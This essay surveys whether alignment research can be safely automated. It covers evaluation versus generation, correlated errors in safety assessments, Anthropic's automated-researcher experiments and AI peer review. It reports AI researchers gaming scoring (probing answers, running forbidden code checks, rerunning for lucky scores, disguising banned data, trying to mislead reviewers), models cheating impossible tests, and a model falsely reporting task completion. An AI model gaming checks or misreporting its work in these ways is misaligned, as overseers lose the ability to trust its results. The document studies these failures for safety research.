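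This count can't show how often persuasive proposals are wrong, because no author picks documents at random from all the persuasive ones. But in their exchange, Christiano and the objector did agree on a crux, which was whether better evaluators make it much easier to delegate alignment research to AI.

Leike answered by separating a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people can judge proposals well enough never to accept a bad one, and he thought this was probably false. The weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at writing them, and he was fairly optimistic about that. He also pointed out that rejecting a good proposal matters much less than accepting a bad one, because a model can always write another.

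Suppose one in 100 AI-written proposals is sound. Reviewers who accept half of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones will accept about ten unsound proposals for every sound one. Much stricter reviewers might accept 10% of the sound ones and only one in 10,000 of the unsound ones. They would accept about ten sound proposals for every unsound one, but would have to judge about 900 proposals for each one they accepted. A model can write 900 proposals quickly, but examining each one for 20 hours would take experts years.

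Another commenter doubted that people can be that strict, because informal arguments have so easily convinced them in the history of cryptography and philosophy. Christiano thought that cryptography supported his side, since recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is clearly easier than inventing it. The commenter replied that designing AES, the US encryption standard, may have taken only a tenth of the effort people had spent learning what makes a cipher good. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. On this view, judging ciphers looks easy only because decades of failed ones taught people what to look for, and alignment researchers have had much less practice.

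### Carlsmith on conceptual research

Christiano thought alignment lay somewhere between mathematics, where judging is far easier than writing, and fields where everything rests on complicated judgments. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (April 2025) sets out which parts of alignment are hard to judge. Work is easiest to evaluate when a number measures progress, such as how often a model lies on a test. Ordinary science has no single score, but researchers can find many mistakes through experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, forecasts of the distant future, and the original papers on iterated amplification and debate. People disagree about such work widely and persistently, so he trusts their judgment of it less.

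Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating research from evaluating the process that produced it. A reviewer often knows that a human colleague was trying to get the right answer, and can rely on this where the work is hard to check. Before trusting an AI system in the same way, developers would have to learn how it behaves on tasks where they can check the answers, or look for signs of deception inside the network. Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental research first and use it to improve methods for judging the rest. He was cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI researcher as good as the best humans without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

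One reader replied that experiments depend on concepts too. The reader had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 10 milliseconds and 1 millisecond. Repeating the experiments would give the same two figures, because the mistake was in an assumption about what one of them measured. Carlsmith answered that he classifies research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking it takes, so the work would count as ordinary science if an experiment could confirm the reader's explanation once somebody had suggested it.

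A researcher can usually check an AI model's claim that a paper is missing a specific important idea, but can't check its claim that nothing is missing. A report of no flaws from an AI critic therefore has the same weakness as one from a human critic, and its value depends on how often that critic finds flaws that are known to be there.

Another reader thought Carlsmith's categories distracted from a simpler scale, from easy to hard to verify. Scientists who are right can keep gathering evidence until the others give in, whereas bad philosophical ideas can survive indefinitely. Carlsmith accepted the scale but wanted to keep the explanation of what makes some work hard to verify. Another objection was that developers can measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue and can recover from failures, while alignment depends on fallible judgment and may allow only one serious failure. Capabilities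 research might therefore be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute took the worry further in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps people decide whether the next is safe. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

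Assessing a proposal depends on tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed. Developers can't safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models, and must judge how much these reveal about the real system. If people reward AI systems that do research for judgments that look right, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some may be unlike human mistakes, such as putting a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which lets the model see that it is being tested.

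Adding up evidence can also mislead if the evidence rests on a shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a system is safe but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose an assessor starts by giving the system a 50% chance of being safe, and each paper's result is three times as likely if it is safe. If the ten results are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 3¹⁰ to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and all ten papers would then report good results whether or not the system was safe, the chance that it is unsafe is about 1 in 11. Checking the papers one at a time would not expose the problem, because each may be correct given its assumptions.

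People make correlated errors too, but AI systems that do research may share the same network, training data and reward, and can produce papers faster than anyone can check how the papers overlap. Later work corrects many such mistakes in other fields, but in alignment, developers may discover a mistake only after they have deployed the system.

Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is. Their examples of current errors are mostly ones that people can catch. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. The claim that future errors will be harder to catch is conceptual, but they suggest ways to test parts of it. In one, a red team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team looks for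 them with AI assistance. In another, non-experts judge work that an expert can check, so researchers can measure how much each form of assistance helps.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has tested automated researchers on problems with a measurable result. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). This stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one 80%, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

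Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23. The AI researchers reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another promising method failed on programming. When the team tried one of the successful methods on a preference dataset with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had adapted it poorly.

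The AI researchers also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some found the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, although they were supposed to rely on the weak model's assessment. None of the human researchers had predicted these tricks, and fixing some led the AI researchers to find others. Someone who read only the final scores could easily have accepted a method that did not work.

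*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August, used stricter controls. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Before each experiment, the copy running it had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change after seeing the result. A separate monitor compared the paper with the code. The copies' leading method beat the untrained model on all ten problems in a final test that the copies never saw.

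Twenty-eight human researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the AI because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts. Taking the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates performance. Giving the AI a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

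Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, the AI researcher had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had disguised banned training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. The test for side effects was less strict. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them, but the methods passed because the test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

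These experiments show that AI systems can already do useful alignment research when a test can measure success, as Carlsmith expected. They do not resolve the objection from Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that an objective test could judge. Leike, now at Anthropic and a co-author of the April study, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not really superhuman yet.

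### AI reviewers

If AI systems can look for flaws cheaply, proposals could get many more reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes the largest trial of AI review so far, at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Each of 22,977 papers received one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score or a recommendation. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 per paper.

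In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The largest difference was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and significance, followed by too much attention to minor points. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had raised concerns people would struggle to notice, 49% said it had missed things people would notice, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation. These are opinions, and an author may overrate a review that carries no risk of rejection.

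The team also tested AI reviewers on known errors, which a language model had inserted into 120 accepted papers to make 783 altered versions. The share of errors found was 21 percentage points higher with the conference's system, which examined different aspects of a paper in separate stages, than with a single request to a model. But one model had invented the errors, and another decided whether each review had found them. If all these models overlook the same kind of error, the test contains no errors of that kind, and the AI reviewers look better than they are.

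The results suggest using AI critics on alignment proposals mainly to check proofs, code and statistics, where someone can confirm what they find. For example, a person could check Claude's counterexample to the stronger theorem about natural latents. An AI critic can also suggest objections to conceptual claims, but its approval of such claims is weak evidence until someone has measured how often it catches serious conceptual flaws. Five reviews by copies of one model are also much closer to one independent review than to five.

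The Alignment Journal plans to start by using AI to find reviewers. A model may suggest a suitable person in a distant field, and an editor can ignore a bad suggestion. The journal is also working on a tool that looks for mistakes an editor can quickly confirm. If the tool proves accurate, the journal may later use it to return flawed papers to their authors before an editor reads them. The authors could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems. Human reviewers would see an AI report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't steer them towards the same points. Authors and reviewers may use AI but remain responsible for any mistakes it makes, and reviewers have to say whether they used it.

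The journal's editors are also interested in a 2025 proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu, in which an author and a reviewer each try to convince an AI arbitrator. Allen-Zhu and Xu argue that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, checking a review is easier than reviewing, and ruling on a dispute is easiest because both sides have already presented their arguments. Their evidence comes from one rejected conference paper. The editors expect the method to work better for factual disputes than for disagreements about a paper's importance.

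Authors will also adapt to whatever an AI reviewer rewards. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that people can game any automated policy that decides which papers get attention, because no checklist can guarantee good science. People can still use such tools, but the designers have to ask what behaviour each one will encourage. If a forum promoted proposals that passed a known AI critic, authors would revise their drafts until the critic had no objections, and its approval would then be much weaker evidence that a proposal was sound.

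### More papers than people can read

AI systems also write papers, and people still have to decide which ones to trust. If the number of proposals doubles while the number of readers stays the same, a proposal that would have had four independent readers gets two. If each reader has a 20% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, the chance that they all miss it rises from 41% to 64%.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that people under pressure to review large quantities of AI-written research will catch fewer of its mistakes. If hurrying halved each reader's chance of finding the flaw from 20% to 10%, the two remaining readers would both miss it 81% of the time.

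The AI researchers in the August experiments produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, which is one reason each method needed a short paper. A clear paper saves readers some time in learning what the AI researcher tried and why, but they still have to find out whether the method works.

According to *An alignment journal*, the new journal's editors expect to reject poor submissions by hand at first, before reviewers see them, and do not know how soon they will need automated help. Readers could trust Lorell's 2026 proof without asking how well Lorell understood it, because Lean had checked it. No equivalent tool can check a conceptual proposal, so its author's understanding matters more. An author who can't explain which premises the proposal depends on, or what would happen if one of them were false, will not be able to tell whether an objection is fatal. Forum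 moderators could ask authors to record short answers to both questions before experts spend 20 hours looking for a flaw.
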